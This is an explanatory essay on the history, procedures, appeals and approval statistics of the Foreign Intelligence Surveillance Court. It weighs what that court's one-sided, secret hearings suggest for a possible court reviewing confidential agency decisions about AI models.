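# Lessons of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for secret adjudication of AI matters

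## How the surveillance court works and what an AI equivalent would review

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) is a federal court in Washington, D.C. that rules on government requests to wiretap, search or otherwise collect information for foreign intelligence. Congress created it in 1978. Its judges review classified files in secret, and in most cases they hear only from the government. The court has been checking secret executive branch decisions for longer than any other American court.

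The FISC's record is relevant to AI because government agencies now hold non-public information about AI systems. In several disputes of 2026, agencies acted against AI developers under laws that permit secret evidence or secret procedures. When an agency keeps an AI model off the market or allows it on, outsiders may be unable to judge the decision because they cannot see the evidence. A specialized court like the FISC could review such decisions, or lawyers with security clearances could argue over the secret evidence in ordinary courts.

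### Why Congress created the court

Presidents had long ordered wiretaps for intelligence purposes without asking a judge. It was unclear whether the Constitution allowed this inside the United States. The Supreme Court had expressly declined to decide the question, and some lower courts had accepted the practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee found that the executive branch had consistently spied without warrants on people and groups at home because of their political views rather than any real threat to national security.

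Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which President Carter signed on October 25, 1978. The government could still watch foreign agents in secret, but it now first needed a judge's approval for most wiretaps of those agents inside the country.

The court's job has grown a good deal since, as Robert Timothy Reagan (2023) recounts in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Litigation*, written for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. At first the act covered only electronic surveillance. In 1981 the Justice Department asked the court to reject the department's own request for a physical search for lack of jurisdiction, and the presiding judge did so in the court's first public opinion. Congress added physical searches in 1994, and business records and devices that log whom a phone calls in 1998. In 2001 it relaxed the central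 test by requiring foreign intelligence to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance rather than "the purpose." A tribunal for AI might also start with a narrow role, and there is little reason to assume the role would stay narrow.

### Judges and appeals

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) has eleven judges, up from seven before 2001. All are sitting federal district judges whom the Senate has already confirmed, and the Chief Justice of the United States assigns them to the FISC as a part-time duty. According to the court's public account of its work, they undergo an updated background investigation because they will regularly read top-secret material. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, they serve at most seven years and cannot serve a second term. They must come from at least seven judicial circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington.

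The president has no say in who serves on the FISC. This is a real safeguard, because the president's own Justice Department is usually the only party before the court. But the Chief Justice alone chooses all of its judges, as well as the three judges of the Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISC.

The government is usually the only party able to appeal a FISC decision. A judge who refuses an application must write down the reasons, and the government can then take the sealed record to the Court of Review and from there to the Supreme Court. It cannot try another FISC judge instead, because the statute bars any judge from hearing an application that a colleague has already denied, unless the full court sits. When a judge approves an application, nobody appeals, because the target does not know that the case exists. The Court of Review heard its first appeal in 2002, twenty-four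 years after its creation, and ruled for the government, rejecting changes that the FISC had made to the rules for handling intercepted material.

Since 2015, the FISC must also send the Court of Review any question of law that it thinks deserves a second look, for the sake of uniformity or the interests of justice. The judges who have just ruled still decide whether to refer a question.

Companies ordered to help with surveillance can also challenge the orders, and in those cases the FISC has worked much more like an ordinary court. Yahoo refused to comply with government directives in 2007. Both sides filed briefs, and Yahoo lost in the FISC in 2008 and again on appeal later that year. In 2022 a company whose name remains secret challenged a directive under Section 702, which covers surveillance of foreigners abroad. After briefs from both sides and a hearing, the FISC modified the directive,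 and the Court of Review upheld that ruling in 2023. Of the court's work, these cases most resemble an AI developer contesting an order, because the judge heard from a party with lawyers, a motive to object and first-hand knowledge of the technology.

People often confuse the terms *ex parte* and *in camera*. A proceeding is *ex parte* when the judge hears from only one side, and *in camera* when the judge hears or reads the matter in private. Yahoo's case took place out of public view, but it was not ex parte. Police apply for an ordinary search warrant alone and in private, but if a prosecution follows, the defendant can usually challenge the warrant in open court. An ordinary surveillance application to the FISC is both ex parte and in camera, and it generally stays that way permanently.

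### One application, from draft to order

Suppose an FBI agent suspects that an American is working for a foreign intelligence service and wants to tap the suspect's phone. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the steps inside the executive branch. The agent fills in a request form that sets out the facts and explains why the case needs a wiretap. Supervisors and lawyers in the field office approve the form, followed by unit chiefs, section chiefs and lawyers at headquarters. An attorney in the Justice Department's National Security Division then writes the application, using the form and anything else the agent supplies. The agent also builds a "Woods File," a folder that must contain a supporting document for every fact in the application.

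Once the agent has affirmed that the draft is accurate, a Justice Department supervisor releases a proposed application, or "read copy," to the court. It is nearly final but lacks the senior officials' signatures. Except in emergencies, it must arrive at least seven days before the government wants a ruling. One FISC judge is on duty each week. The court's staff does not tell the government which one until the close of business on the Friday before, after the deadline for that week's proposed applications has passed, which makes it hard to shop for a friendly judge.

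A staff lawyer of the court reads the draft application first. Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the staff lawyer calls the Justice Department on a secure line, often more than once, to ask for missing facts or raise concerns, and then writes an analysis for the judge that points out weaknesses. The statute now requires such an analysis when the target is an American. It must address whether the evidence is sufficient, any material flaws, and whether the judge should approve, deny or modify the application.

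The judge reads both documents and provisionally decides whether to approve without a hearing or to seek more information, a hearing, conditions, a shorter period, or advice from an amicus (an outside expert with a security clearance). At a hearing, the judge can question the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. In most cases, though, the court's staff lawyer just tells the government which way the judge is leaning. The government can then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, proceed unchanged or drop the matter. The court exercises much of its influence at this stage, before a final application exists.

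The final version of the application needs more signatures. The agent and a supervisor sign a form about the Woods File. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is foreign intelligence and that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain the information. The Attorney General, or one of a few senior officials who may act in that role, approves the application.

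The judge must then find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the phone or account in question. If the target is an American, the finding cannot rest solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, a limit restated in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Misc. 19-02 Order* (2019). An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can ask to renew it. The judge may also attach a supplemental order that requires the government to report back. Another order requires the phone or internet company to help and to keep the surveillance secret, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, explains in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*.

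Many people review each application carefully, but nearly all of them work from facts that one case agent gathered. The staff lawyer is the closest thing most applications have to an opponent, but works for the judge, not the target, and cannot interview the target's friends or call a rival witness. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the court relies on the government's declaration that the facts behind probable cause are sound. The process therefore depends heavily on the duty of candor, which requires a lawyer in a one-sided proceeding to tell the judge even the facts that hurt the lawyer's own case.

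### Approving a year of rules at once

Section 702 works differently, and it grew out of a program that had bypassed the court. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the Bush administration collected international communications without FISA orders because it considered the procedures too burdensome. After the program became public in 2005, the administration went to the FISC. In January 2007 the court allowed the government to decide for itself whether there was probable cause to link someone in a conversation to Al Qaeda or an affiliated group. When the order came up for renewal that May, the court instead required its own approval for each target. The administration complained to Congress of an "intelligence gap," and Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 and Section 702 in July 2008.

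Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification and several sets of rules to the court. Targeting rules govern how agencies choose foreigners abroad. Minimization rules limit what agencies may acquire, keep and share about Americans whose messages they collect incidentally. Querying rules say when an official may search the collected material. A judge decides whether the certification and rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. An approval lasts up to a year. The judge does not rule on individual targets; after approval, the agencies choose them and direct communications companies to help.

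This review takes longer than matters on the weekly docket. The government usually sends a draft about a month before the final version, several staff lawyers examine it, and the court is supposed to appoint an amicus unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. A judge who finds a defect orders the government to fix it within 30 days or to stop. The judge must give written reasons whether or not there is a defect.

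In an individual case, the judge decides whether the evidence about one person is good enough, while in a Section 702 case the judge decides whether a set of rules is lawful and, at the next annual review, whether officials followed the previous set. A single Section 702 ruling can change how the government treats a very large number of people. But reviewing the rules tells the judge little about whether any particular target was a sensible choice, and the judge learns of violations largely from the government's own reports.

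An AI court would face the same two kinds of request. An agency could ask it to approve one decision about one model, based on the evidence about that model, or to approve a testing procedure that sets which tests to run, what score triggers a restriction, and who may override the result. Generalist judges would probably find the procedure easier to assess than a model's score, but in approving it they would also be approving decisions not yet made.

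Section 702 expired in June 2026. CBS News reported in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* that it was due to lapse on June 12, after the president's choice of a new intelligence chief had complicated its renewal. Collection continues because existing court orders remain valid until they run out. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives March 17, 2027 as the end date.

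### Three grounds for secrecy

The FISC says it holds closed hearings because a public hearing would warn the target and because the files are classified. The first reason seldom applies to AI, since a developer knows that its model exists and normally soon learns that an agency has blocked it. There may be exceptions, such as an investigation of a supplier that an agency suspects of working with a foreign government. In most AI cases, though, the argument for secrecy has to depend on the nature of the information, and "confidential" covers three quite different kinds of information.

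**Classification** protects the government's secrets. An authorized official restricts information because its release could damage national security, and then only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. The restriction can exclude the company the information is about. If an intelligence agency learns from a source abroad that foreign spies have entered a developer's network, the developer may never read the report, even when the government acts on it.

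**Trade secrecy** protects a company mainly from its competitors. It covers information that has commercial value because others do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Agencies often receive such material, and the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for their employees to disclose it without legal authority. In a dispute between a developer and an agency over the developer's own model, trade secrecy can justify withholding the developer's secrets from rivals, researchers and the public, but not from the developer, who already knows them. Courts routinely handle trade secrets, usually through protective orders that let the other side's lawyers and experts see the material but forbid them to pass it on.

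Legislators want companies to report trouble early and frankly, so they write reporting laws that keep the reports confidential and, in some cases, prevent their use against the company that filed them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, exempted developers' reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records act. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 also keeps companies' reports out of evidence in court. The wording of the statute alone determines how far this confidentiality extends, so a security clearance does not entitle anyone to see the reports.

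A report that criminals used a model to attack a power company could fall under three sets of secrecy rules at once. The description of the model's safeguards may be a trade secret, the attackers' identity may be classified, and a reporting law may cover the whole document. Treating all of it as classified would be simplest for an agency, but would prevent the developer from reading passages it had supplied. A security clearance alone also does not make someone a suitable reader, since a cleared expert who consults for a competing laboratory is a poor choice to read the developer's trade secrets.

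### What agencies may know, and what they may decide

Confidential AI information, in the sense that matters here, means non-public facts about AI systems in an agency's hands, on any of the three grounds. Most of it falls into these groups:

- Evaluation results, meaning what a model did when testers tried to get it to help with a cyberattack, say, or a biological weapon. The test questions are sensitive too. Publishing them could give dangerous hints, and developers could train later models on them, which would spoil the test.
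- Security details, such as how a developer guards its models against theft and where the holes are.
- Incident reports about misuse, accidents or a model that acted outside its instructions.
- Model internals: the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the working model), the architecture, the training data and methods, and the design of the safeguards.

Judges would find much of this harder than a FISA application. Probable cause is an old legal standard, and FISC judges apply it in their ordinary work as district judges. Judging whether a test score means that a model will cause serious harm requires forecasting the effects of a new technology, and specialists disagree about such forecasts even when they have all the data. A judge could confirm that an agency ran the test it claimed to run but still not know whether it was the right test.

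The difficulty also depends on what the agency decides. If the agency blocks a model, the developer has every reason to object and probably knows more about the model than the agency does. The developer might answer that the testers switched off a safeguard that customers cannot switch off, but only if someone tells it how the test was done. A similar problem arises with a supply-chain-risk designation, which is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. The designation can shut the supplier out of federal contracts, so the supplier will want to fight it, but the case against the supplier may consist of intelligence that it is not allowed to see.

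If the agency clears the model, the developer is content and nobody else has the file. People whom a mistake might harm cannot know that, for instance, two of the testers dissented. The situation is similar when the FISC approves a wiretap, since the government, the only party before the court, has got what it asked for.

An agency may also receive an alarming incident report and do nothing. Courts seldom review such choices. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that an agency's refusal to take enforcement action is presumptively unreviewable. A judge would also have no order to set aside, and there may be no administrative record, the information an agency relied on and a court would normally examine. If a reporting law keeps the incident report confidential, the people it concerns may not know that the agency had a decision to make.

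## The arguments for and against hearing only one side

In most American cases, each side gathers its own facts and arguments, and the judge chooses between them. When that cannot work, judges usually investigate more themselves, such as by reading disputed documents in private. Margaret Kwoka, in *The Procedural Exceptionalism of National Security Secrecy* (2017), evaluates secret proceedings against these two methods. The FISC seldom hears two sides, so its defenders have to explain why one is enough.

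The government's argument for one-sided hearings has changed little since the 1970s. Griffin Bell, President Carter's Attorney General, modeled the court's hearings on the wiretap procedure in a 1968 crime law, under which a judge hears only from the government. When Congress asked him about letting in an opponent, according to Simon Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2021), Bell answered that the executive branch had its own internal checks, that intelligence work needed quick decisions, and that officials would tell the court less if an adversary were listening. Deputy Attorney General James Cole still relied on the same tradition at a 2013 Senate hearing, which PBS's *debate over the secret court that approves surveillance* covered. Senator Richard Durbin called the process "loaded" because only the government presented a case to the court.

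Defenders of the court give four reasons for hearing only the government's side. Judges issue ordinary search warrants the same way. Telling a suspected spy about a wiretap would defeat its purpose. The court's judges are independent of the agencies that come before them. Government lawyers who face no opponent owe the judge a duty of candor, which partly makes up for the opponent's absence. All four reasons are at least partly true, but they support weaker conclusions than the court's defenders have drawn from them.

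### The comparison with search warrants

John Bates (2014), a former presiding judge of the FISC, pointed out in comments to Congress on the judiciary's behalf that district courts receive dozens of one-sided requests in criminal investigations every day. Giving FISC targets an advocate would therefore protect suspected foreign agents and terrorists better, at that stage, than ordinary Americans under criminal investigation.

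He was right about that stage, but a criminal case has later stages. James Carr, who served on the FISC from 2002 to 2008, told the Senate that the subject of an ordinary search knows it has happened. That person can challenge the search if prosecutors bring charges, and even without charges can try to recover seized property or perhaps sue. Chin notes that most FISA surveillance never leads to a prosecution, so the target never hears of it.

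In 1978, a few months before Congress created the FISC, the Supreme Court held in *Franks v. Delaware* that a court must throw out evidence if the officer who applied for the warrant lied or was reckless about the truth, and the rest of the application could not have justified the search. Without such a rule, the justices reasoned, an officer could deceive a judge and be confident that the deception was worthwhile. They also thought the original hearing gave weak protection against lies, because a judge who hears only the officer knows nothing that might contradict the officer's story. One-sided warrant hearings are tolerable partly because a defendant can challenge the warrant afterward.

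Adel Daoud was one of the few FISA targets who learned of the surveillance. Prosecutors charged him with trying to detonate an explosive in an FBI sting and notified him that they would use FISA evidence. In January 2014 a trial judge became the first to order the government to show a surveillance application to defense lawyers, who in this case had security clearances. The Seventh Circuit (2014), the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed her order. Judge Richard Posner wrote that cleared lawyers might still accidentally reveal secrets in their zeal for a client, and that a clearance does not by itself give anyone a need to know. He and his colleagues read the file themselves, found the surveillance lawful, and promised to explain why in a classified opinion.

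Judge Ilana Rovner joined that ruling but wrote separately that the *Franks* safeguard does not work in FISA cases. A defendant has to identify the false passage in the application. Daoud could not do so because he had never seen the application, and the judges who had seen it did not know what he had really said and done. To her knowledge, no defendant facing FISA evidence had ever obtained a *Franks* hearing.

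Rovner considered ways around the problem and found most of them inadequate. A defendant could give the judge his own account to compare with the government's, but he would have to guess what the government had alleged, recall a vast number of messages, and perhaps incriminate himself. Showing the application to a lawyer with a security clearance might not help much either, because the lawyer could not ask the client whether it was true. Rovner proposed only that, when an application quotes a defendant's emails or posts, the judge should ask for the complete originals and check that the government quoted them fairly. A judge reviewing an AI agency's summary of a test could similarly ask for the full test logs and check the summary against them.

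A commentary in Lawfare replied that the problem has no real solution, because only declassifying the application would put the defendant in an ordinary defendant's position, and in many cases the government would rather drop the prosecution. That is probably true, and it is a reason to accept a weaker safeguard. It also means conceding that FISA targets lack the protection that makes ordinary warrants acceptable.

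The comparison is weaker still when the court approves a whole program. The judge must then decide what a statute permits, and agencies apply that reading to people the judge has never heard of. James Robertson, who resigned from the FISC in 2005, told a federal privacy board that approving programs had made the court "something like an administrative agency," writing rules for other bodies to apply (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). Jim Baker, a longtime intelligence lawyer and a defender of FISA, thought program review was at the outer limit of what anyone could expect of a court.

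Bates answered that programs make up a small part of the docket. In 2012 the court received 1,856 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches and 212 for business records, and most depended on the facts about a particular target. But the number of cases is a poor measure of how many people the rulings affect, because a few orders let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect telephone records in bulk, including those of people nobody suspected of anything.

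### Notice and independence

The argument about notice is the strongest of the four, because a wiretap is of little use once the target knows about it, and no procedural reform will change that. It justifies excluding the target from the hearing, but not necessarily a lawyer with a security clearance, who could argue against the government without telling the target anything. A surveillance program also has no single target to warn, although officials may have good reason to keep its technical details secret. In an August letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Bates (2014) gave the example of an opinion about a new surveillance method, which could teach legitimate targets how to evade it.

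The need for surprise also ends when the surveillance does. Telling the target afterward can't spoil the surveillance, though it may still expose an informant or a technique. Bates understood that the government usually treats a target's identity as classified during an investigation and for at least several years afterward.

Independence matters because a judge who doesn't depend on the agency is freer to refuse it. But an independent judge can still lack facts and lean toward approval out of caution. One former FISC judge told Chin that he "didn't want to turn something down and have a catastrophe occur," though he also did not want to disregard the statute or the Fourth Amendment. If a judge wrongly refuses a wiretap, an attack may follow and everyone will know, whereas most likely nobody will ever find out about a wrongly approved one. Judges reviewing an AI agency's warning that a model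 is dangerous would feel the same pressure to side with the agency.

Kwoka also makes a psychological argument, drawn from work by Susan Nevelow Mart and Tom Ginsburg on lawsuits over access to government records. Judges may dwell on a vivid disaster and overlook how unlikely it is. They may also trust information more because it is secret and defer too readily to executive expertise. This is a plausible explanation of why judges seldom overrule claims of secrecy, but nobody has tested it on FISC judges at work.

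### What candor can and cannot do

Government lawyers before the FISC must disclose the weaknesses in their own case, which lawyers in an ordinary lawsuit may leave for the other side to find. Bates wrote that the government's lawyers routinely disclosed information that hurt their applications, and he thought the court could not do its job without this. There is no reason to doubt him, but he could not have noticed what the lawyers left out.

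Even an honest lawyer cannot disclose facts they were never told. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, a challenge to Section 702 that the Supreme Court decided in 2013, the government's top advocate assured the justices that prosecutors would notify any defendant against whom they used evidence from the program. According to Kwoka, Justice Department lawyers had apparently decided that they often did not have to notify defendants, for example when they had used the surveillance only to obtain an ordinary warrant. The advocate seems not to have known this. The department later changed its position, but it had sent only five such notices by the time Kwoka wrote, the last in April 2014.

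The duty of candor can also lead the government to admit errors only after judges have ruled on its applications. In disclosures that the FISC described in 2002, the government said that 75 earlier applications connected with major terrorist attacks contained misstatements and omissions, some of them about the FBI's own past relationship with a target. The court barred one FBI agent from ever appearing before it again.

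A lawyer must also see why a fact matters, and an opponent is hardest to replace here because people notice the weak points in a case when they are trying to defeat it. Suppose an agency's lawyer tells a judge that a model gave dangerous help in three of a hundred attempts. The lawyer may not know that the testers changed their scoring rule halfway through, or may know and consider it a technicality. The developer's engineers would probably ask about it immediately.

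### Errors, secret law and legitimacy

Critics' objections to one-sided hearings go beyond a few bad applications. Kwoka argues that when courts drop their usual procedures to protect national security secrets, they make more mistakes, let law develop in secret, and lose the trust of the people they shut out.

Her best example of a mistake is the case of Ellen Knauff, who had fled Hitler's Germany, worked as a civilian for the U.S. Army and married an American. When Knauff tried to enter the United States, the Attorney General excluded her on secret evidence and without a hearing, and the Supreme Court upheld his decision in 1950. After a public campaign she got a hearing, where the government accused her of spying. She showed that her supposedly suspicious visits to the Czech embassy were about a passport and that she had no access to secrets at the time in question, and she was allowed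 to stay. A judge who read just the file could not have supplied those explanations, because only Knauff knew them.

Kwoka admits that such cases are anecdotes. Measuring how often courts err about secrets would require a fair sample of the secrets, including those still hidden. The FBI's applications to watch Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, came to light only because of an exceptional political row. Cases also tend to become famous because something went wrong, and Knauff's case, like most of Kwoka's examples, did not come from the FISC. Kwoka's examples are good evidence that one-sided procedures hide errors, but they do not show how common the errors are.

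Kwoka uses "secret law" to mean rules and interpretations that officials act on but the public cannot read. A court that hears no opponent can adopt a weak reading of a statute, and nobody outside can point this out. Courts often reassure the public that someone else can bring the challenge. In *Clapper*, the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not sue because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. It pointed to other checks, including the FISC's own review and challenges by criminal defendants, but prosecutors had not been notifying those defendants of the surveillance.

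The NSA's collection of telephone records is the clearest case of law made this way. The FISC had approved the program, which Americans learned of in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. The leak let the American Civil Liberties Union prove that the program affected it, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the statute did not authorize the program. One of the appeals court's judges, Robert Sack, suggested that an opposing lawyer might have improved the FISC's decisions. The FISC might have ruled the same way after hearing one, since judges often disagree about statutes, but it would at least have heard about the weakness in the government's reading.

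Kwoka's argument about trust rests on psychological research on procedural justice. People are more willing to obey the law when they regard legal institutions as legitimate, and they judge legitimacy largely by whether the decision-maker was neutral and let them take part. Someone excluded from a proceeding lacks this reason to accept defeat, and Kwoka suggests that some will act outside the legal process, including by leaking information.

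She has less evidence that one-sided hearings produce this distrust. In a poll from the summer of 2013, 53 percent of Americans thought that courts and other rules provided too little supervision of government data collection, and 18 percent thought there was enough. But the poll was taken just after the Snowden revelations, and people may have disliked the surveillance more than the hearings. The argument is stronger for people with a direct stake, because a company that loses its market over a file it never read will find it hard to believe that the judge understood the file.

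### How the judges reply

Judges who have served on the FISC mostly reject the idea that they approve whatever agencies want. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, told a privacy conference in Washington in March 2026 that the court was no "rubber stamp" (MLex, 2026). He said judges require changes to about 20 percent of applications. They might ask how the government knows that the target, rather than his wife, will be using a computer, or whether a suspicious contact could have been innocent.

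These questions show a judge reading critically, but a thin or unclear application can prompt them. A clearly written application that omits an inconvenient fact gives the judge no reason to ask about it. Robertson said the court was "not a rubber stamp" but also that "this process needs an adversary," according to The Hill's *Former judge calls for FISA court improvements*. CBS News' *Former judge admits flaws with secret FISA court* quotes him as explaining that "a judge needs to hear both sides of a case."

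Bates wrote the fullest argument against giving the court a permanent public advocate. He agreed that real adversaries are excellent at testing facts, but thought the advocate would not be a real adversary, because it would have no client and could not interview the target or the target's friends without revealing the surveillance. Since most FISC cases depend on facts, he thought the advocate would add little to most of them.

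Bates also expected an advocate to cause harm. He thought that whenever one took part, the court's staff would have to stop their informal calls to the government or include the advocate in them. A duty judge may handle 40 or more applications in a week, and an advocate would need time to read and answer them. He worried most that agencies might hold back sensitive or damaging facts from what he called "a permanent bureaucratic adversary," or decide not to seek the surveillance at all. He preferred to let the judges appoint an outside adviser when they wanted one, and in 2015 Congress set up a roughly similar system with a panel of cleared lawyers.

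Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, replied in Lawfare's *Judge Bates and a FISA "Special Advocate"* that Bates was attacking a proposal few people had made. Most of the bills would have used the advocate only in a small number of cases that set new precedents for surveillance programs, not for individual wiretaps. Congress had already let companies contest the orders they received, so it evidently did not think an opponent with a security clearance would ruin the court's work. The court could already invite outside lawyers, but Vladeck could find no sign that it had done so for the telephone program.

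Vladeck has the stronger argument about programs. The worry about candor is real, but it is an odd defense of the present system because it implies that officials obey their duty to the court only when nobody else is likely to use what they disclose. Criminal prosecutors routinely face a similar choice between revealing evidence and doing without it. Bates is more convincing about individual wiretaps, since an advocate who cannot speak to the target or investigate would struggle to find a false statement. But Vladeck's answer still leaves one side supplying all the facts in those applications, as one side did in the Page applications.

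Laurence Silberman, who sat on the Court of Review's first case, instead told Chin that it had been "a big mistake" to give judges these decisions at all, because they are unelected and not equipped to make them. He had feared in 1978 that the executive branch would stop policing itself once it could point to a judge's approval. An AI agency could be tempted to do the same.

### Who is absent from an AI case

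An AI developer is in a very different position from Daoud. It normally knows of the decision against it and holds much of the evidence, including training records, usage records and the model itself. It can rerun a test and bring engineers to explain the result. Most of the reasons for excluding a surveillance target therefore do not apply, and a judge who excluded the developer would lose the best available source of corrections.

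The developer still needs to know what the agency has alleged. Daoud knew what he had done but could not tell which of his acts the government had described, or how. A developer told only that its model is "a security risk" has better records and more lawyers than Daoud had, but it too must guess at the allegations. A fair summary of the agency's reasons would often let it respond. If the case rests on intelligence about a foreign agent on the developer's staff, for example, even a summary may reveal the source, and the case is then much more like those before the FISC.

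When the agency decides in the developer's favor, the absent party is the public. The judge might hear from lawyers for both the agency and the developer, but both would want the same result. This could be worse than an openly one-sided hearing, because the special duty to volunteer facts that hurt their case applies to lawyers who appear without an opponent, and each side could claim the other as its opponent. A court would have to impose the duty on both of them expressly.

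Bates's main objection to a public advocate is also weaker in such a case. If everyone involved protected the developer's trade secrets, an advocate could question the agency's testers and consult outside researchers without alerting a spy. But the advocate would still have no client to give instructions, and some members of the public would want the model kept off the market until the agency had retested it, while others would want to start using it.

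## What the approval statistics show

For most of the court's history, outsiders had little to judge it by except annual totals. From 1979 through 2014, the FISC rejected 12 of roughly 36,700 applications for surveillance or searches, counting partial denials, according to the official figures collected in EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*. The table lists no rejections for the first 24 years.

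Those early zeros leave out the 1981 search application that the Justice Department itself asked the court to reject. They also leave out a 1997 application that a judge declined to approve as written, despite finding probable cause. The government moved to withdraw it once the matter was moot. In 2002 the court approved two applications only with changes, and the government appealed these as partial denials, but the table shows zero for that year too.

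The first denials in the table date from 2003, when there were four. Notes in an older version, EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*, show that two of them were followed by approvals. In one case the government submitted amended orders the same day, and the court approved them. In the other the court partly reconsidered, and in 2004 it approved a revised application against the same target.

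Judges also refuse very few wiretap applications in criminal cases. Walton told the Senate that from 2008 through 2012, they failed to authorize only five of 13,593, a lower rate of refusal than the FISC's. This answers the suggestion that FISC judges are unusually compliant, but the low rates in both settings may just mean that judges who hear only the government nearly always agree with it.

### Two ways of counting

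In 2015 Congress ordered the judiciary to publish its own yearly figures. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sorts the FISC's decisions into orders granted, modified, denied in part and denied in full. The table below gives its figures for 2024 and 2025. The 2025 numbers come from a letter to Congress in which the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported them alongside its own figures.

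| Type of application | Received | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and searches, 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| Surveillance and searches, 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |
| Business records, 2024 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Business records, 2025 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All types, 2024 | 352 | 267 | 72 | 15 | 0 |

The total for 2024 also includes 35 applications to monitor Americans abroad and one for a device that logs phone numbers. One surveillance application was still pending at the end of the year. Three of the 72 modifications concerned Section 702 certifications, which are not counted among the 352 applications.

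An order counts as modified if the judge changes its substance. The judge might add a duty to report back, change the description of the target or the phone, tighten the rules for handling Americans' information, or shorten the order's duration. If the judge approves only some of the phones or accounts on the government's list, the Administrative Office counts that as a partial denial.

Much of the court's influence falls outside these categories. When a staff lawyer's questions lead the government to add facts to its application in support of probable cause, the Administrative Office doesn't count that as a modification, because the proposed order hasn't changed. It does count cutting an order from 90 days to 80. The figures may therefore miss the most useful thing the staff lawyers do, which is to make the government explain itself better.

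The Justice Department's figures differ because the department counts only what happens after the government files a final, signed application. The Administrative Office also counts changes that the court prompted at the draft stage, and it counts a draft as denied if the government dropped it after learning that the judge would not approve it. For 2025, the Justice Department reported 254 final applications for surveillance or searches, with changes to the orders in eight of those seeking electronic surveillance. The Administrative Office reported 82 modifications. It also reported that the court had modified all three business records orders, while the Justice Department reported no changes to them. Both counts are accurate, but someone who saw only the Justice Department's would think that the judges had done almost nothing.

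This difference in method caused confusion when the new figures first appeared. *The FISA Court Rejected Far More Applications Last Year* (2018), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, reported that the share of combined applications (those seeking both surveillance and a search) the court approved unchanged fell from 79 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2017. For all types of request in 2017, Law & Crime listed 26 full denials, 50 partial denials and 391 modifications. Some press reports called this a record number of rejections. Nine days after its first post, emptywheel published a correction, *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018). Nobody had counted abandoned drafts in earlier years, so the 2017 total could not be called a record.

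Since 2016 the figures have been roughly comparable. By the Administrative Office's method, the court modified 21 to 26 percent of surveillance and search applications each year through 2024, and denied 2 to 7 percent in whole or in part. Boasberg's March 2026 estimate of 20 percent fits the 2024 figures well. But the Justice Department's letter a month later gave higher figures for 2025, with modifications in 32 percent of cases. The judges may have become stricter, or the government's drafts worse. Judges may also have begun attaching one standard condition to many similar orders.

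The court modified 200 of 212 business-records orders in 2012 but only 4 of 170 in 2014, by the Justice Department's count. The totals alone don't show what changed, but it's hard to believe that the judges went from distrusting nearly every request to trusting nearly every one in two years.

The annual counts can also omit a denial when the government applies in one year and the court rules in the next. In January 2025 the court denied an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each place or account it wanted to watch. Yet by the Justice Department's count, the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance filed in 2025. The most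 likely explanation is that the FBI had applied in 2024, since the Administrative Office separately noted one application carried over from that year. If so, the denial may not appear in the count for either year.

### The rubber-stamp charge and the selection effect

Members of Congress, particularly House Republicans, have called the court a "rubber stamp," as The Record's *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency* reported. The usual reply is that weak applications seldom reach a ruling. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told The Record that by the time a judge sees the final version of an application, the government may have "weeded out some things that were problematic."

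An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the government sends the court 1,000 drafts in a year, withdraws 100 after hearing the court's objections, and files the other 900. Judges modify 200 of these, deny 10 and approve 690 as written. The denial rate is 10 out of 900, or about 1 percent, so a newspaper could truthfully report that the court approves about 99 percent of the applications it rules on. But the court changed or stopped 310 of the 1,000 drafts, or 31 percent.

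The applications that reach a ruling are a biased sample of what the government wanted, because the worst ones have already dropped out. The Administrative Office's method partly corrects for this by counting a withdrawn draft as a denial if the government dropped it after learning that the judge would say no. If all 100 withdrawn drafts met that condition, the denial rate would be 11 percent.

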